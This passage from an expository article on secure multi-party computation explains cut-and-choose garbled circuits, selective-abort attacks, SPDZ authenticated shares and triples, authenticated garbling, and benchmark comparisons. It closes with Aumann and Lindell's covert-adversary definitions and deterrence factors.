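Suppose there are 300 imaginary servers, BGW tolerates 99 corrupted ones, and each watchlist contains 30 chosen at random. Ben already sees the data of the 30 servers on his own list, so he has to cheat on at least 70 others to exceed the limit. His chance of avoiding all 30 servers on Ana's list is about 1 in 4,700. If he cheats on only a few servers, he may well escape notice, but BGW corrects the errors and he gains nothing. Increasing the number of servers, the corruption limit and the watchlist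 size tenfold makes his chance of success negligible.

If oblivious transfer is available, the communication in Ishai and colleagues' compiler grows in proportion to circuit size, as in the best semi-honest protocols. In the best earlier protocol of this kind, communication grew in proportion to the circuit size times k³, where k is the security parameter, often 128 in practice. But the compiler's overhead grows with the number of parties.

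Hazay, Venkitasubramaniam and Weiss removed this growth in 2020. Their compiled protocol sends at most a constant factor more data than GMW's semi-honest protocol, for any number of parties and with or without an honest majority. The factor can be as low as two for typical circuits that do arithmetic on large numbers. For circuits that work on single bits, they proved that the factor is constant but didn't determine its value, and the error-correcting codes they rely on for these circuits haven't yet proved practical. Their result limits only communication, so computing time may grow by a larger factor.

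## Garbled circuits checked by opening a random sample

The GMW compiler makes each party prove that every message is correct. If a party can prepare many interchangeable versions of a message, the other party can instead inspect a random sample and use the rest, which takes less work. This works well for garbled circuits, a two-party protocol that Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s for semi-honest parties. Yao's protocol takes a fixed number of rounds however complicated the function is, while BGW needs more rounds for every extra layer of multiplications.

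### Garbling one AND gate

Stanford's *Multi-party computation II*, a set of lecture slides, starts with a single AND gate. Such a gate could tell Ana and Ben whether both hold a 1, meaning that they both want to work together. Ana is the "garbler" and Ben the "evaluator". Ana draws four random keys: A₀ and A₁ for the two possible values of her bit, and B₀ and B₁ for the two possible values of Ben's. She then encrypts each line of the gate's truth table with the two matching keys:

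| Ana's bit | Ben's bit | Keys that open the line | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | A₀ and B₀ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | A₀ and B₁ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | A₁ and B₀ | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | A₁ and B₁ | 1 |

Ana shuffles the four encrypted lines and sends them to Ben with the key for her own bit. The key is a random number, so Ben can't tell whether it is A₀ or A₁.

Ben also needs the key for his bit, which is either B₀ or B₁. He gets only that key, through oblivious transfer, and Ana doesn't find out which one it is. If he asked for it openly, he would reveal his bit, and if Ana sent him both keys, he could open two lines and work out hers.

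Ben can now decrypt exactly one line. Ana can add a string of zeros to the contents of each line so that he recognises the one that decrypted properly. If his bit is 0, the result is 0 whatever Ana's bit is, and the shuffling hides which line he decrypted. He then tells Ana the result.

For a larger function, Ana builds a circuit of many gates and draws a pair of keys for every wire. Each line of a gate's table now contains a key for that gate's output wire, and Ben uses the key he recovers to open a line in the next gate's table. He works through the circuit with one key per wire and doesn't know which values the keys represent. Ana tells him what the keys mean only for the final output wires. With 128-bit keys, a 16-byte key represents each bit in the computation.

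### A wrong circuit looks like a right one

A malicious Ben can't do much harm here and is much less dangerous than a malicious Ana. Ben has only one key per wire, so he can't run the circuit on a second input, provided the oblivious transfer is secure against malicious parties, which the cube-root version is not.

Suppose Ana and Ben want to find out whether Ana earns more than Ben. Ana could keep the circuit's wiring but fill in the tables so that the output is "yes" when Ben's salary is odd. Ben would receive the expected number of random-looking ciphertexts, each gate would decrypt properly, and he would get a plausible answer. When he reported it, Ana would learn whether his salary is odd, which she couldn't have learned in the ideal world by lying about her own salary.

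Ana could prove that she garbled the right circuit, but this requires many exponentiations, which are slow public-key operations. In *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer*, Lindell and Pinkas examined a protocol by Jarecki and Shmatikov that takes this approach. It needs about 720 exponentiations per gate, or nearly 24 million for a 33,000-gate circuit for the encryption algorithm AES.

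### Opening some circuits and evaluating the rest

The alternative is cut-and-choose, which Chaum had used in 1983 for a kind of digital signature:

1. Ana garbles the same circuit s times, with new random keys each time, and sends Ben all the copies.
2. Ben picks a random subset and asks Ana to open it by revealing all the random numbers she used.
3. Ben checks that each opened copy is a correct garbling of the agreed circuit. If one isn't, he stops.
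4. He discards the opened copies and evaluates the others.

Opening a random sample catches Ana if she garbles many copies wrongly. But if she garbles only one wrongly and Ben opens half of them, the bad copy has an even chance of being among those he evaluates. He may then get different outputs from different copies.

The disagreement proves that Ana cheated, but if Ben responds by stopping, he can reveal part of his input to her. Suppose her one bad circuit gives the correct result if the first bit of Ben's input is 1 and random garbage if it is 0. If Ben doesn't open that circuit, he sees a disagreement only when his first bit is 0, so Ana learns the bit from whether he stops. Cryptographers call this a selective-abort attack, in which a party arranges a failure that depends on someone else's secret, then watches whether the failure happens.

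Ben therefore has to continue as if he had noticed nothing and take the majority output of the evaluated circuits. Stopping in step 3 is safe because a failed check there depends on which copies he picked, not on his input.

To force a wrong majority, Ana needs bad circuits to make up more than half of the copies Ben evaluates, with none among those he opens. If there are eight circuits and Ben opens four, her best plan is to make three bad ones. Ben has 70 ways to choose four circuits, and five of them avoid all the bad ones, so she succeeds 1 time in 14. In general she makes about a quarter of the circuits bad, and her chance is roughly

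**C(3s/4, s/2) / C(s, s/2) ≈ 2^(−0.311s),**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

A common target for Ana's chance of cheating successfully is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, which takes 128 circuits. The earlier bound for this method, proved in 2007, was only 2^(−s/17) for s circuits, which would require 680. More computing power doesn't improve Ana's chance, because she has to fix the circuits before she knows which ones Ben will open.

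shelat and Shen found that opening 60% of the circuits is the best choice for majority voting. The chance of cheating falls to 2^(−0.32s), so 125 circuits are enough. But checking a circuit takes more work than evaluating it, because Ben has to check every line of every table. By Lindell's count, the two parties perform 850 encryptions per gate this way, compared with 832 when they use 128 circuits and open half. The saving is in the amount of data they send.

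### Two ways to cheat with correct circuits

Even if every circuit is correct, Ana can use different inputs in different copies. Suppose Ben has a yes-or-no opinion on each of three job candidates, and the function lets Ana ask about one of them. If she asks about each candidate in a third of the evaluated circuits, she learns from the majority output whether Ben likes at least two of the three, which she could not learn by asking about only one.

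Ben's input is easy to keep consistent because the parties run one oblivious transfer for each of its bits, which delivers the keys for that bit in all the circuits at once. To keep Ana's input consistent, the 2007 protocol used nearly 3.3 million commitments for a 128-bit input and 160 circuits. An implementation took 18 to 40 minutes to compute AES.

Lindell and Pinkas replaced these commitments with structured keys. Ana draws a secret number for each possible value of each of her input bits and another for each circuit, and combines the two to make each key. She can then give a short zero-knowledge proof that her keys stand for the same input in every circuit. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* describes an alternative by shelat and Shen. Ana commits to her inputs, and Ben then picks a hash function at random. Each circuit also outputs a hash of Ana's input mixed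 with random bits. Inconsistent inputs almost certainly give different hashes, but the hashes reveal nothing about the input.

Ana can also cheat in the oblivious transfer. For Ben's first input bit, she could offer a correct key for 1 but a useless one for 0. If the bit is 0, Ben can't evaluate any circuit and has to stop, which reveals the bit to Ana. Opening circuits doesn't expose this if Ana sends the keys for the opened circuits separately, because she can send correct keys for those circuits.

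One defence is for Ben to replace each input bit with, say, 40 random bits that add up to an even number if the original was 0 and an odd number if it was 1. Any 39 of them are completely random, so Ana learns nothing from a failure that depends on 39 or fewer. If she tampers with all 40 transfers, Ben will almost certainly receive a useless key whatever his original bit was. But this encoding makes his input much longer.

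Lindell and Pinkas avoid the longer input by combining the check with the transfer. In their "cut-and-choose oblivious transfer", Ben receives both keys for every circuit he has chosen to open and only the key for his own bit in the others. Ana doesn't yet know which circuits he has chosen, so if she offers useless keys, he is likely to find them in the circuits he checks.

### Making the cheater's input the penalty

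Under majority voting, Ben may have clear proof that Ana cheated but be unable to use it. Lindell's *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries* (2015) describes a protocol, first presented in 2013, that lets him use the proof without revealing that he has it. Brandão independently found a similar improvement.

1. Ana garbles 40 circuits. They all use the same pair of keys for each output wire, but their other keys differ. She also sends a hash of every output key, so that Ben can recognise a valid key but can't work out one he hasn't obtained.
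2. Ben has tossed a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open or evaluate it. Once he has the circuits, he announces his choice and evaluates those he won't open. If two of them disagree about an output bit, he ends up with both keys for that wire. Honest circuits would never give him both, so the pair proves that Ana cheated.
3. The parties run a second secure computation. Ana enters the same input as before. Ben enters the pair of keys if he has one and random numbers if he doesn't. A genuine pair gives him Ana's input, and anything else gives him nothing. Ana receives no output in either case.
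4. Ana opens the chosen circuits, and Ben stops if any of them is bad.
5. If the evaluated circuits agreed, Ben accepts their output. If they disagreed, he uses Ana's input and his own to compute the correct result himself.

Ana can't tell how Ben got his result, so she can't learn anything about his input from a disagreement. They must run the second computation every time, because running it only after a disagreement would reveal that there had been one. Ana must also wait until it finishes before opening any circuits. An opened circuit shows both keys for every output wire, and Ben could present those keys as false proof that an honest Ana had cheated.

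She also has to use the same input in both computations. If she used different inputs, Ben's final result might show which computation it came from. The proof of consistent inputs prevents this because it covers both computations.

Ben now needs only one correct circuit among those he evaluates. Ana succeeds only if his coin tosses open every good circuit and leave every bad one unopened, and only one pattern of tosses does that. With s circuits the chance is 2⁻ˢ, so 40 circuits meet the target that required at least 125 with majority voting. If Ben always opened exactly half of the circuits, he would need 44, because Ana could rule out every pattern that doesn't open half.

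The second computation uses majority voting with about three times as many circuits, but they are tiny because their size depends on the length of Ana's input, not on the function. For AES with a 128-bit input, they add about 16,000 garbled gates to the 272,000 in the 40 main circuits. Lindell estimated that the whole protocol sends about 178 million bits, compared with 450 million for majority voting. The protocol needs more exponentiations, however, and for very small functions the second computation adds more work than it saves.

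### Sharing the checks between many runs

A single run seems to need 40 circuits, because there is always some chance that Ben's coin tosses will match Ana's pattern of good and bad circuits. Ana and Ben can use fewer circuits per run if they plan to compute the same function many times on different inputs. *Cut-and-Choose Yao-Based Secure Computation in the Online/Offline and Batch Settings*, by Lindell and Riva, describes a protocol in which Ana garbles the circuits for all the runs together. Ben opens a random sample, then sorts the rest at random into "buckets", one for each run. As long as every bucket contains at least one good circuit, a version of Lindell's second computation protects Ben.

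| Runs | Circuits opened | Circuits evaluated per run | Average garbled per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | about 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 45% | 11 | 20 |
| 32 | 25% | 10 | 13.34 |
| 1,024 | 15% | 6 | 7.06 |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 4 | 4.08 |

For 1,024 runs, Ana garbles 7,229 circuits and Ben opens 1,085 of them. If she makes six bad ones, just enough to fill a bucket, Ben misses all six about 38% of the time, but the chance that they then land in the same bucket is about 1 in 73 quadrillion. If she makes 100 bad ones, Ben misses them all only about 1 time in 13 million. The chance that some six of them then fill a bucket is higher than with only six bad circuits, but still only about 1 in 60 million.

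The proof of cheating must change because different runs can legitimately give different outputs. If all the circuits shared their output keys, Ben would soon collect both keys for some wire and could use them to obtain an honest Ana's input. Lindell and Riva therefore have Ana choose a separate secret for each bucket, which Ben can recover only from contradictory outputs within that bucket. The parties can also do most of the computation before they know their inputs, so Ben has only a few circuits to evaluate when he needs an answer.

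### Circuits for Bitcoin

Authenticated garbling, which needs only one garbled circuit, has since become another way to make two-party computation secure against malicious adversaries. But cut-and-choose has a new use in Bitcoin, whose scripting language is too limited to check complicated proofs. *BABE* (Garg, Kolonelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a borrower who puts up bitcoins as collateral for a loan on another blockchain. To get them back, the borrower has to prove that the loan has been repaid. If the lender disputes this, the borrower needs a garbled circuit that the lender prepared in advance, and could lose the coins if the circuit is faulty.

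The borrower therefore opens most of the lender's circuits before locking up any money. Only one of the unopened circuits needs to be good. If the lender makes N circuits and the borrower leaves M unopened, the chance that every opened circuit is good and every unopened one is bad is at most 1/C(N, M).

Each kept circuit adds data that the lender may have to publish on Bitcoin, where space is expensive, so it can be worth making many more circuits to keep fewer. To reach 2⁻⁴⁰, the borrower can keep 10 out of 78, 7 out of 181 or 4 out of 2,268. In Garg and colleagues' tests, setup took 6 seconds with 78 circuits and 97 seconds with 2,268. Keeping only three would take 18,756 circuits and more than 12 minutes.

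*Mosaic* (Khambhati, Tiwari et al., 2026) removes this trade-off with a technique similar to Shamir's secret sharing. The keys for the different copies of a circuit are points on one polynomial, and the opened copies reveal one point too few to determine it. When the garbler later publishes its input on Bitcoin, it supplies the missing point, and the evaluator can work out the keys for all the unopened copies. The amount of published data therefore doesn't depend on the number of copies.

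### When a random sample is enough

Cut-and-choose works for garbled circuits because they meet five conditions:

- The instances are interchangeable. Any correct garbling can do the job, so it doesn't matter which ones Ben uses up. The steps of a plan usually don't meet this condition, because each has its own job.
- Ana commits to every instance before Ben chooses. She doesn't have to send whole circuits for this. She can send a hash of each one and open it later by revealing the short random seed that she made it from. Ben regenerates the circuit and compares hashes, so opened circuits add almost nothing to the data they send.
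- Ben's choice is unpredictable. If Ana could predict just 10 of his 40 coin tosses in Lindell's protocol, her chance of success would rise about a thousandfold, from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻³⁰.
- Ben has a reliable test. He knows the agreed circuit and receives all of Ana's random numbers, so he can repeat the garbling and detect any difference.
- Ben can discard what he opens. An opened circuit is useless for the real computation because its keys are no longer secret. But it reveals nothing about Ana's input, because she hasn't given Ben the keys for her input in that circuit.

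Nielsen and Orlandi's LEGO protocol (2009) applies cut-and-choose to single gates, which Ben then joins into a circuit, so even one run spreads the checks over thousands of gates. In a common version, all the gates depend on one secret number, which opening a gate completely would reveal. Ben can therefore test a gate on only one of its four input combinations, and may catch a bad gate only a quarter of the time. He needs larger buckets to compensate for this weaker test.

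The messages in the GMW compiler do not meet the last condition. In the cube-root protocol, for example, Ben's pair of numbers depends on which bit he wants. If he opened it by revealing his random numbers, Ana would see which number he had cubed. Preparing a hundred such pairs would not help, because each one he opened would give away his choice. He therefore has to prove that the message is correct without opening it.

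## Authenticated shares and today's price of malicious security

A party who can't open a message for inspection can still attach a tag to the data in it. In the salary protocol, Carla could announce a false number because it looked as random as the true one. SPDZ, which Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published in 2012, gives every shared value a tag that she can't adjust to match a false value. SPDZ works even if all but one of the parties are malicious, although the malicious parties can still stop the protocol from finishing.

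### A tag under a key that nobody knows

The parties hold additive shares of a random key α that none of them knows. For every secret x, they hold shares of both x and αx. Here is an example modulo 11 with α = 3 and x = 7, so that αx is 21, or 10 modulo 11:

| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum, modulo 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares of α | 4 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Shares of x | 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Shares of αx | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |

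To open x, all three announce their shares of it. Suppose Carla announces 7 instead of 5, which changes the result from 7 to 9. To check the result, each party multiplies 9 by their share of α and subtracts the product from their share of αx. This gives 10 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 4 for Carla. The three numbers add up to 5 modulo 11, but with the true x they would have added up to 0.

If Carla changes x by δ, she must add αδ to her number in the check to hide the lie. Here δ is 2, so she needed to add 6 and report 10 instead of 4. But she knows only her own share of α, so all eleven values of α are equally likely to her, and each requires a different correction. As with Rabin and Ben-Or's tags, her chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and negligible with a large prime.

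The parties commit to their numbers before anyone reveals one. Otherwise, Carla could wait to hear Ana's 10 and Ben's 2, then announce 10 to bring the sum to 0. If the check fails, the honest parties stop. Whether it fails depends only on α and Carla's lie, so she learns nothing about anyone's input from the failure.

Rabin and Ben-Or's tags needed a separate key for every pair of parties. In SPDZ each party stores only one extra number per value, however many parties there are. The tags also remain valid under addition, because adding shares of αx and αy gives shares of α(x + y).

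Computers work most naturally modulo a power of two, but the check is weaker there. Suppose Carla changes x by δ = 8 modulo 16. Then αδ is 0 if α is even and 8 if α is odd, so she has a 1/2 chance of guessing αδ. The SPDZ2k variant does the arithmetic with s extra bits, which lowers her chance to at most 2⁻ˢ.

### Multiplying with triples made in advance

To multiply shared values, SPDZ uses a method that Donald Beaver published in the early 1990s. The parties prepare a triple, which consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x by y, they open e = x − a and d = y − b. These reveal nothing about x and y, because a and b are random and the parties use each triple only once. The product is

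**xy = c + d·a + e·b + e·d.**

For example, take x = 7, y = 2 and the triple 4, 9 and 3 (4 times 9 is 36, or 3 modulo 11). The parties open e = 3 and d = 4. The formula gives 3 + 16 + 27 + 12 = 58, which is 3 modulo 11, as is 7 times 2. Since e and d are public, the formula only adds shared values and multiplies them by known numbers. Each party can therefore compute its shares of xy and of the tag for xy without sending anything more.

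Triples don't depend on the inputs, or even on the function, so the parties can make them in advance, in a stage called preprocessing. One method uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose Ana holds a random number u and Ben a random number v. Ana sends Ben an encryption of u. He multiplies it by v, subtracts a random number r and sends back the result. Ana decrypts this to get uv − r and Ben keeps r, so they now hold shares of uv. Doing this for every pair of shares of a and b gives shares of c. Preprocessing is the slow part, and the work left once the inputs are known is mostly simple arithmetic.

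A malicious party could spoil a triple while the parties are making it. If c is 5 instead of 3, any product computed with it will be off by 2. The tags don't reveal this, because they only show that a value hasn't changed since it received its tag. The parties therefore check the triple against a second one with the same b:

1. They make a second triple with a′ = 6, b = 9 and c′ = 10.
2. Once both triples are fixed, they jointly pick a public random number r, say 5.
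3. They open m = r·a + a′, which is 26, or 4 modulo 11.
4. They compute w = r·c + c′ − m·b and open it. Correct triples give 0, but here w is 25 + 10 − 36 = −1, or 10 modulo 11.

If c is wrong by Δ and c′ by Δ′, then w = rΔ + Δ′. The cheater has to choose both errors before learning r, and if Δ isn't 0, only one of the eleven possible values of r makes w equal 0 and lets the errors go undetected. Cryptographers call this check a "sacrifice" because the parties discard the second triple afterwards.

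Sacrificing one triple is enough to check another when the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. For single bits, the random challenge r can only be 0 or 1, so the check would miss half of all errors. De Viti and colleagues note that protocols for single bits, such as Tinier, use cut-and-choose instead.

### Tags inside a garbled circuit

SPDZ needs a round of messages for every layer of multiplications. According to *Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017), a round takes at least half a millisecond even on a local network. The encryption algorithm AES has about 50 such layers, so computing it with SPDZ would take at least 25 milliseconds. The paper's method, authenticated garbling, keeps the number of rounds fixed, as in Yao's protocol, and uses one garbled circuit, whereas cut-and-choose needs about 40 for a single run.

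Ben can't check a whole garbled table, but a tag on each line would let him check the one line he decrypts. Heath (2025) explains in *Authenticated Garbling* that tags alone would still allow a selective-abort attack, in which Ana spoils only the line for two 0s and watches whether Ben stops.

Authenticated garbling hides from Ana which line Ben will use. During preprocessing, the parties create a random bit, called a mask, for every wire. Each party holds only an authenticated share of the mask, so neither knows its value. Ben sees only masked bits, which are the real bits flipped wherever the mask is 1. If Ana spoils one of the four lines, Ben has a 1 in 4 chance of using it whatever the real bits are, so she learns nothing about them if he stops.

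Ana doesn't know the masks, so she can't fill in the table on her own. Instead, she and Ben each hold a share of every line. Ben combines the two shares of the line he needs and checks the tag on Ana's share of the masked output bit.

Later protocols send less data. *Actively Secure Half-Gates with Minimum Overhead under Duplex Networks* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares several of them with half-gates, a standard semi-honest method that sends 256 bits for each AND gate and nothing for gates that add bits modulo 2. The table gives bits per AND gate, with the ratio to half-gates in brackets. HSS, KRRW and DILO are older protocols named after their authors' initials, and the first two figures include later improvements to their preprocessing.

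| Protocol | Busier direction | Both directions together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-gates, semi-honest | 256 | 256 |
| HSS | 1,035 (4.04×) | 2,070 (8.09×) |
| KRRW | 647 (2.53×) | 1,038 (4.05×) |
| DILO | 577 (2.25×) | 581 (2.27×) |
| Cui and colleagues, first variant | 261 (1.02×) | 522 (2.04×) |
| Cui and colleagues, second variant | 299 (1.17×) | 300 (1.17×) |

In the first variant, each party garbles a circuit for the other, and they check that the two runs agree on every wire. This doubles the total data sent, but most wired connections can carry data both ways at once, so the second circuit adds little delay. On most wireless connections, the two directions share the same capacity, so 2.04 is the relevant figure.

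These ratios compare only bits per gate, averaged over a large circuit. They leave out computing time, rounds, and most of the fixed startup overhead. Both variants need eight rounds of preprocessing, compared with one for half-gates, and the first variant needs an extra round online.

The ratios also depend on using half-gates as the baseline. A newer semi-honest method called three-halves sends only 192 bits per AND gate, and Cui and colleagues knew of no way to authenticate it. Their second variant sends about 1.56 times as much data as three-halves, compared with about 1.17 times as much as half-gates.

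The baseline has since fallen much further. *BitGC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) describes a semi-honest method that uses homomorphic encryption to send one bit per gate. *Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends it to protect against malicious parties, also with little communication.

### Nearly free communication with an honest majority

With an honest majority, the parties can detect a false Shamir share without tags, but they still have to check their multiplications. For protocols of this kind that provide security with abort, communication has fallen from 7 times the semi-honest amount to 2 times, and then to nearly the same amount.

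The parties can reach a factor of two by doing every multiplication twice, once on the values themselves and once on the values multiplied by a secret α, and comparing the results at the end. To bring the factor close to one, they check all the multiplications together. If they have computed a million products, they pick a random number, multiply each claimed equation by a different power of it, and add the equations. This leaves one claim to check, about a sum of a million products.

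With Shamir shares, a sum of products takes no more communication than a single product, because each party adds up its own products before sending anything. The parties can therefore exchange a few messages to replace the claim with one that has half as many terms. Twenty steps reduce a million terms to one. The extra messages are a tiny fraction of those needed for the million multiplications, but the parties also need more rounds and local computation.

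### Benchmarks on real machines

Counting messages doesn't show how long a computation takes. In December 2025, De Viti and colleagues compared 25 protocols on the same cluster, using a software framework called MP-SPDZ. The protocols had to compare two lists of numbers, sort a list, multiply two lists term by term and add up the results, and multiply two matrices. Most runs used three parties with one processor core each, and the researchers stopped any run that took longer than ten minutes. They sorted the protocols into four threat categories. These were the fastest protocols in each category for two of the tasks:

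| Adversary | Majority | Comparing two lists | Multiplying two matrices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-honest | Honest | Yao | Ring |
| Semi-honest | Dishonest | Hemi and Temi | Hemi and Temi |
| Malicious | Honest | PS-Rep-Ring and SY-Rep-Ring | SY-Rep-Ring |
| Malicious | Dishonest | Tinier | LowGear |

Yao's two-party protocol is listed under "honest majority" because De Viti and colleagues treat it as a three-party protocol with one idle party. Tinier works on single bits, which suits comparisons, while LowGear efficiently produces the many triples that matrix operations require. Speed varies widely even within one category. When sorting, some of the malicious honest-majority protocols took about 35 times as long as the fastest one.

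De Viti and colleagues compared two lists using Yao's protocol, which is semi-honest, and PS-Rep-Ring, which is maliciously secure, with the network limited to between 1 and 20 gigabits per second. At the low end of this range, Yao's protocol was slower because it represents each bit with a 128-bit key and so sends far more data. But PS-Rep-Ring relies on at least two of its three parties being honest, while Yao's protocol needs only two parties and protects each from the other. Adding a third party can therefore save more time than the checks against cheating add, if the users can find one they trust not to conspire.

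A test from July 2026 better isolates the effect of the adversary model. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a system for two parties, one with a neural network and the other with an input such as an image. It tries to prove that no small change to the input could change the network's answer, without showing either party's data to the other. Song and colleagues also ran the same calculation with two general protocols, SPDZ2k and Semi2k, on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Semi2k is SPDZ2k without the steps that protect against malicious parties.

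| Version | Adversary | Online time | Data sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi2k | Semi-honest | 183 s | 1.26 TB |
| SPDZ2k | Malicious | 586 s | 10.88 TB |
| SecureCROWN | Semi-honest | 4.3 s | 113 MB |

Protecting against malicious parties multiplied the running time by about 3.2 and the amount of data by about 8.7. Designing the protocol for the task made a much larger difference to speed, since SecureCROWN was more than 40 times faster than Semi2k. SecureCROWN's figures exclude about 14 seconds of preprocessing and 5.7 GB of prepared data, which Song and colleagues assume a trusted dealer supplies. They expect a specialised version with malicious security to have much lower overhead than SPDZ2k, but they haven't built one.

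### Why the ratios differ so much

Even a single protocol doesn't have one fixed overhead. Wang and colleagues measured authenticated garbling in 2017 on two tasks, AES and the hash function SHA-256:

| Task | Semi-honest | Malicious, single run | Malicious, average over 1,024 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AES | 2.1 ms | 16.61 ms (7.9×) | 6.66 ms (3.2×) |
| SHA-256 | 9.6 ms | 157 ms (16×) | 84.8 ms (8.8×) |

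Repeated runs take less time each because the parties can spread the preprocessing checks over more gates. The choice of which stages to time affects the comparison even more. The online part of the single maliciously secure AES run took 0.93 milliseconds, less than half the time of the whole semi-honest run, so someone who counted only this part could wrongly conclude that malicious security made the computation faster.

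The ratios for data and time also differ, because running time includes computation as well as communication. In Song and colleagues' test, data grew much more than time. On a slower network, sending the data would take up more of the running time, so the time ratio would probably move closer to the data ratio of 8.7.

The number of honest parties explains much of the remaining difference. With an honest majority, the parties can check their multiplications using shares they already have, but otherwise they need tags and authenticated triples, which take a lot of work to generate. A communication ratio near 1 with an honest majority is therefore weak evidence about the running time of a two-party system.

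### Why many systems in 2026 still assume semi-honest parties

Song and colleagues call the semi-honest model standard for a first design, but it is a significant limitation for SecureCROWN. At the end of the protocol, the network owner sends a share of the result to the data owner, who adds it to their own share and accepts the network as robust if the sum is positive. A malicious network owner could get a fragile network accepted by adding a suitable number to the share before sending it, much as Carla changed the salary total.

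Other researchers improve one component and leave protection against malicious parties to the rest of the system. In *Think Locally Before Computing Jointly*, Yu, Jin and De Micheli (2026) present a tool that rearranges circuits so that one party can compute more of the gates alone. This reduced the resources needed for garbling by 39% in one benchmark. They assume semi-honest parties, but say that a malicious protocol could use the circuits if it added the necessary checks. Those checks would also have to cover the gates computed alone, because a malicious Ana who computes "p and q" herself could enter bits for p, q and the answer that contradict one another.

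Efficiency is another common reason to assume semi-honest adversaries. *Silent Guardians* (Li and Zhang, 2026) lists ten earlier protocols that let outside servers evaluate a decision tree without seeing the tree or the client's data. None of them is secure against malicious servers. Li and Zhang argue that replacing their building blocks with general malicious protocols would usually add many rounds of communication and much computation, a particular problem when the servers are far apart.

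Their own protocol uses a tag similar to SPDZ's. The client picks a secret number A and sends it to two servers in encrypted form. The servers return shares of the answer v and of A·v, and the client checks that the second value is A times the first. Although it protects against a malicious server, the protocol sends 20 times less data than the best earlier one and computes 2.7 times faster. The servers don't have to communicate with each other. However, each client must first download an encrypted description of the tree, which is inefficient for a client with only a few queries. The protocol also doesn't protect against two servers that work together.

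## Covert adversaries and the chance of being caught

Designers who find malicious security too slow can make cheating risky instead of impossible, rather than assume that everyone follows the rules. Aumann and Lindell proposed this in 2007, arguing that many companies, politicians and diplomats would cheat if they could get away with it but can't risk the embarrassment of getting caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) gives their full theory. Like a malicious adversary, a covert adversary can deviate from the protocol in any way, and it may succeed. The protocol guarantees only that the honest parties have a good chance of noticing the cheating.

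### Defining the chance of detection

Cheating here means achieving something that would be impossible in the ideal world with a trusted party. Ana cheats if she learns more about Ben's salary than the output reveals. Using a good pseudorandom generator when the protocol asks for truly random numbers isn't cheating, because she gains nothing from it.

Aumann and Lindell considered two simpler definitions and rejected both. The first covers only adversaries whose messages look like those of an honest party, so it excludes some cheating that is impossible to spot in practice. For example, if the protocol tells Carla to send a random bit and she always sends 1, a single run provides no evidence against her. The definition also gives no guarantee against an adversary who steals everyone's inputs in every run with a one-in-a-million risk of detection.

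The second definition requires the honest parties to catch any cheating adversary with a fixed probability, such as 1/2. No protocol can do this to an adversary that behaves honestly 99% of the time, since there is nothing to catch in the honest runs. The final definition therefore ties detection to how often the adversary cheats:

**If a strategy can lead to successful cheating with probability p, the honest parties catch the cheater with probability at least ε·p.**

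The number ε is called the deterrence factor. With ε = 1/2, an adversary that cheats in 1% of runs has at least a 0.5% chance of being caught per run. The honest parties must all name the same cheater and almost never accuse an honest party. Otherwise, a real cheater could blame the accusation on a fault in the protocol.

The basic definition can count quitting halfway as cheating, even if the party's computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell reply that parties can save their messages to disk and resume later. They also describe a version of their protocol that doesn't treat quitting as cheating, but it needs an oblivious transfer that is secure against malicious parties.

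### What a caught cheater keeps

Aumann and Lindell turn this idea into three formal definitions, each stronger than the one before:

- Failed simulation: The protocol only has to satisfy the ε·p rule, so the risk of detection may depend on the honest party's input, as in a selective-abort attack.
- Explicit cheat: A corrupted party in the ideal world may send the trusted party the instruction "cheat", but it must decide before it learns anything. The trusted party then hands over all the honest parties' inputs. With probability ε it also tells the honest parties who cheated. Otherwise the cheater gets to choose their outputs as well.
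- Strong explicit cheat: The trusted party hands over the inputs only if the cheating goes undetected. A caught cheater learns nothing.

Aumann and Lindell compare the explicit-cheat definition to letting bank robbers keep the money when the police catch them. It differs most clearly from the strong definition when ε = 1, where the honest parties always catch a cheater. The cheater still learns their inputs under the explicit-cheat definition, whereas every attempt to cheat fails under the strong definition, which amounts to malicious security with abort.

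The stronger guarantee required more oblivious transfers. In the 2007 protocols, achieving ε = 1/2 took one transfer for each bit of Ben's input under the weakest definition, two under the middle one, and as many as the security parameter, which is often 128, under the strong one.

### Circuits, shares and ε

The 2010 protocol meets the strong definition with far fewer transfers. Ana garbles ℓ copies of the circuit, and Ben opens all but one at random and evaluates the last. To guard against useless keys in the oblivious transfer, Ben also splits each of his input bits into m random shares. The deterrence factor is

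**ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)).**

The first factor is the chance that Ben opens a particular bad circuit. The second is the minimum chance that Ben receives a useless key if Ana tampers with all m shares of a bit. The factors multiply because Ana can put all the useless keys in a single circuit. Ben then catches her only if he receives one of them and opens that circuit.

With three circuits and three shares, ε is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ten of each, it is 9/10 × 511/512, or about 0.898. Using 25 circuits and five shares gives 0.9, and may suit a small circuit with a long input.

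Opening all but one circuit becomes inefficient at higher values of ε, since 0.99 takes at least 100 circuits. In Lindell's protocol, Ben tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it, and s circuits give ε = 1 − 2^(1−s). The exponent is 1 − s instead of −s to allow for the chance that Ben opens every circuit and has none left to evaluate. Eight circuits are enough for 0.99 and 11 for 0.999, while the older majority-vote method needed 24 for 0.99.

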